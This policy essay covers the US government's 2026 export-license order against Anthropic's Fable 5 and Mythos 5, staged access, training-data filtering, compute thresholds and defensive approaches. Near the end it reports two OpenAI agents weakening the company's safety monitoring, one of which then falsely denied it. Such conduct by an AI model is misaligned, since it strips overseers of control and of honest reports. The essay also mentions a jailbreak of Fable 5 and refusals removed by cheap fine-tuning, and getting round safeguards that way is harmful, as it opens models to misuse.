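The US government has already stopped a frontier model without adopting any of these proposals. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a license before making either model available to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees.

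*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company shut off all access to both models late the same day. *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (EIN Presswire, 2026) says the company cut off Americans too because it couldn't reliably check users' nationalities in real time. Anthropic's other models kept working.

The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026) says that officials believed someone had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards, but that the Commerce Department's letter gave no details. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter, and Bloomberg published the text four days later.

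By the end of June the department had authorized release to certain trusted partners. As Scott Alexander recounts in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the department let Fable return to the public only after Anthropic promised extra safeguards against hacking and terrorism. Anthropic itself chose to keep Mythos unavailable to the public.

The episode shows how much easier it is to control a hosted model than a downloaded one. Anthropic withdrew Fable from every customer worldwide within hours, and nobody had to inspect or lock a device.

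It also shows how a rule for one developer can affect everyone who uses its models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need a way to check AI users' nationality. If such orders became common, people might have to show a passport to use a chatbot. Those checks would affect far more people than the know-your-customer rules for renting thousands of chips.

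The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs an export license. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog discusses whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. If so, the same power could cover many other online services, since most also process requests from abroad and return results. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

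Since then, the process has become more regular but no more open. President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI in June, and his administration later drew up a framework for dealing with developers. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration hadn't published the framework by October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the current approach into law. That would be an improvement even for people who dislike licensing, because a developer could then read the criteria and argue in court that its model met them.

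### Choosing who gets a model and what it learns

Developers can also restrict access to their own models. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces a shift in US policy to that announcement. Until then, Trump administration officials had mostly dismissed warnings about AI and national security and concentrated on blocking state safety laws.

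This staged access gives defenders a short head start. The open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on one of Anthropic's hacking tests within about five months of the announcement. The developer also has to decide which defenders get the model first. A large software company is an obvious choice, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have nobody to vouch for them.

Moonshot tried another method with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on November 4, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web, this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, which means it failed about twice as many tasks. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the removal erased only about a sixth of the new model's improvement.

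Removing dangerous material from training data probably works better against biological weapons than against hacking. Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which a model also learns from ordinary code, while building a pathogen depends more on specialized facts that a developer can leave out. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered biological weapons material out of the training data of small models. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the filtering did not make them worse at unrelated tasks.

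Filtering a model's training data gives much stronger protection than training it to refuse, since researchers removed the refusals from Llama 2 Chat for $200. But *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. An agent that can search the web might find the missing facts itself. Filtering is most useful when the facts are hard to find or recognize.

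No law in the table requires a company to filter its training data, and Moonshot did so voluntarily. A developer that doesn't share Moonshot's concerns can publish a model trained on unfiltered data, and users can download that model instead.

### Models that the rules miss

Most of the leading open-weight models come from China, where American regulators have little power. The EU's law covers any developer that offers a model in Europe, and the Commission could fine a Chinese company with European customers. The Commission would have much less power over a company that released its model for free and had no business in Europe. Under California's law, a startup with less than $500 million in annual revenue avoids most of the duties, even if its model is among the most capable in the world.

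The United States could stop American companies from hosting Chinese models, but Alexander thinks this would not be very effective. He thinks it would work if China stopped its own companies from producing them. Strict American rules on open weights might therefore do little more than move users to Chinese models, unless China adopted similar rules.

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's account, Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor have adopted such models, which are cheap, easy to customize and effective. The report calls their use a security risk and warns that removing the models later would take years. It recommends barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and supporting American open models as a replacement.

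Those limits would be fairly narrow, leaving private individuals and most companies free to use any model they liked. They are also meant for a different danger than misuse. They could protect a power company from a model with a hidden flaw, but they wouldn't stop an attacker without a federal contract from running Kimi at home. Better American open models might reduce dependence on China while giving attackers more models to choose from.

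Foreign developers can also copy some of an American model's abilities by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A bill that the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced in July would let AI companies share information about foreign distillation attacks and coordinate their responses. That could slow copying, but a company with millions of customers will find it hard to tell which of them are collecting training data.

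Changes made after release are another gap. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, $200 pays for 100 hours:

100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations a second = 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP

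That is about 23,000 times below the threshold. The Commission has good reason to ignore such small jobs, because otherwise every student who adapted a model for a class project would be regulated. But small jobs are enough to remove a model's safeguards.

Compute thresholds also miss efficient models. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. Yet it was the basis for DeepSeek R1, which soon caught up with OpenAI's o1-preview on several tests. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, then in a little over two years developers will be able to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today while staying below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

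Some methods make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. For example, Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, describes a model that generates many answers and picks the best, or reasons for longer before it answers. In his illustration, this could let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise take 10^26. He also notes that the existing thresholds count only training compute, not how much a company spends on running the model.

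Lowering the thresholds would cover more of these models, but also more harmless ones. Belfield wanted the threshold to rise over time so that it would keep covering only a few frontier systems. As chips get cheaper, more small companies will cross a fixed threshold, but each increase to spare them will also exempt some efficient models with dangerous abilities. It is probably best to use compute to decide which models to examine and test results to decide which duties apply. The Commission's power to designate models below its threshold is a step in that direction.

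Ansari also looks at controls that apply while a model runs, such as monitoring prompts and verifying which model a company is using. Of the 20 methods he rates, 15 rely on technology that commercial providers already use. They work against ordinary users when the company running the model cooperates. None is adequate against a government that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning removes the controls built into a model, though the hosting platform's checks can remain. His ratings assume a commercial provider, so they don't apply to someone running an open-weight model on their own computer.

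### Strengthening defenses instead

If developer rules can't stop dangerous models from spreading, governments could focus on making attacks less harmful. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think society should prepare for capable models to be widely available, because training is getting cheaper and more people are learning how to do it.

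They argue that a model may lack the context to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be selling shoes or trying to steal a password, and the request can look the same in both cases. An email provider is better placed to catch the fraud because it can see that a message came from a new address, went to 10,000 people and links to a fake bank website. Browsers, banks and operating systems add further checks. Those defenses work the same way whether the attacker used a hosted model, an open one or no AI at all.

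Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that restricting models to a few organizations can make society more fragile. If most companies depend on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all, and outsiders will have fewer chances to study the models and find it. They still support some duties on developers, including transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and their position on these is close to SB 53. But they disagree with the MONITOR Act's supporters about whether a company should need permission to release a model.

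The case for strengthening defenses is strongest for fraud and ordinary hacking, where attacks are frequent and defenders can learn from each one. This approach also avoids most of the objections to locked devices, since a bank can tighten its checks without restricting anyone's laptop. However, the organizations under attack have to pay for it, and some are hospitals and small towns with little money for security.

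The main reply is that some attacks may move faster than any defense. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed that an attacker can now take advantage of a published fix before many users have installed it. Browser makers can send updates sooner, but the owner of an old medical scanner may wait months for a fix or never get one.

People would have even less chance to learn from experience with a pathogen. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators approved the first widely tested vaccine about 11 months later, which was a record. By then, millions of people had caught the virus. Some defenses can be ready before an attack, such as better ventilation, stockpiles of masks and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They would also reduce the damage from natural epidemics, so they are worth paying for even if AI never helps anyone build a weapon. But they take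 years to put in place, and nobody knows how well they would work against a pathogen designed to evade them.

Defenders also increasingly rely on AI, which is a problem if the AI is the source of the danger. ABC News reported that in October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. A bank's fraud filter is no help against an agent that a developer has already let into its own internal systems.

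These gaps are an argument for using both approaches, because rules on developers can delay a dangerous ability while defenders prepare. The delay helps only if defenders use it. Staged access to Mythos provided about five months, which is enough time for a software company to repair a great deal but not for a hospital that needs two years to replace its old equipment.
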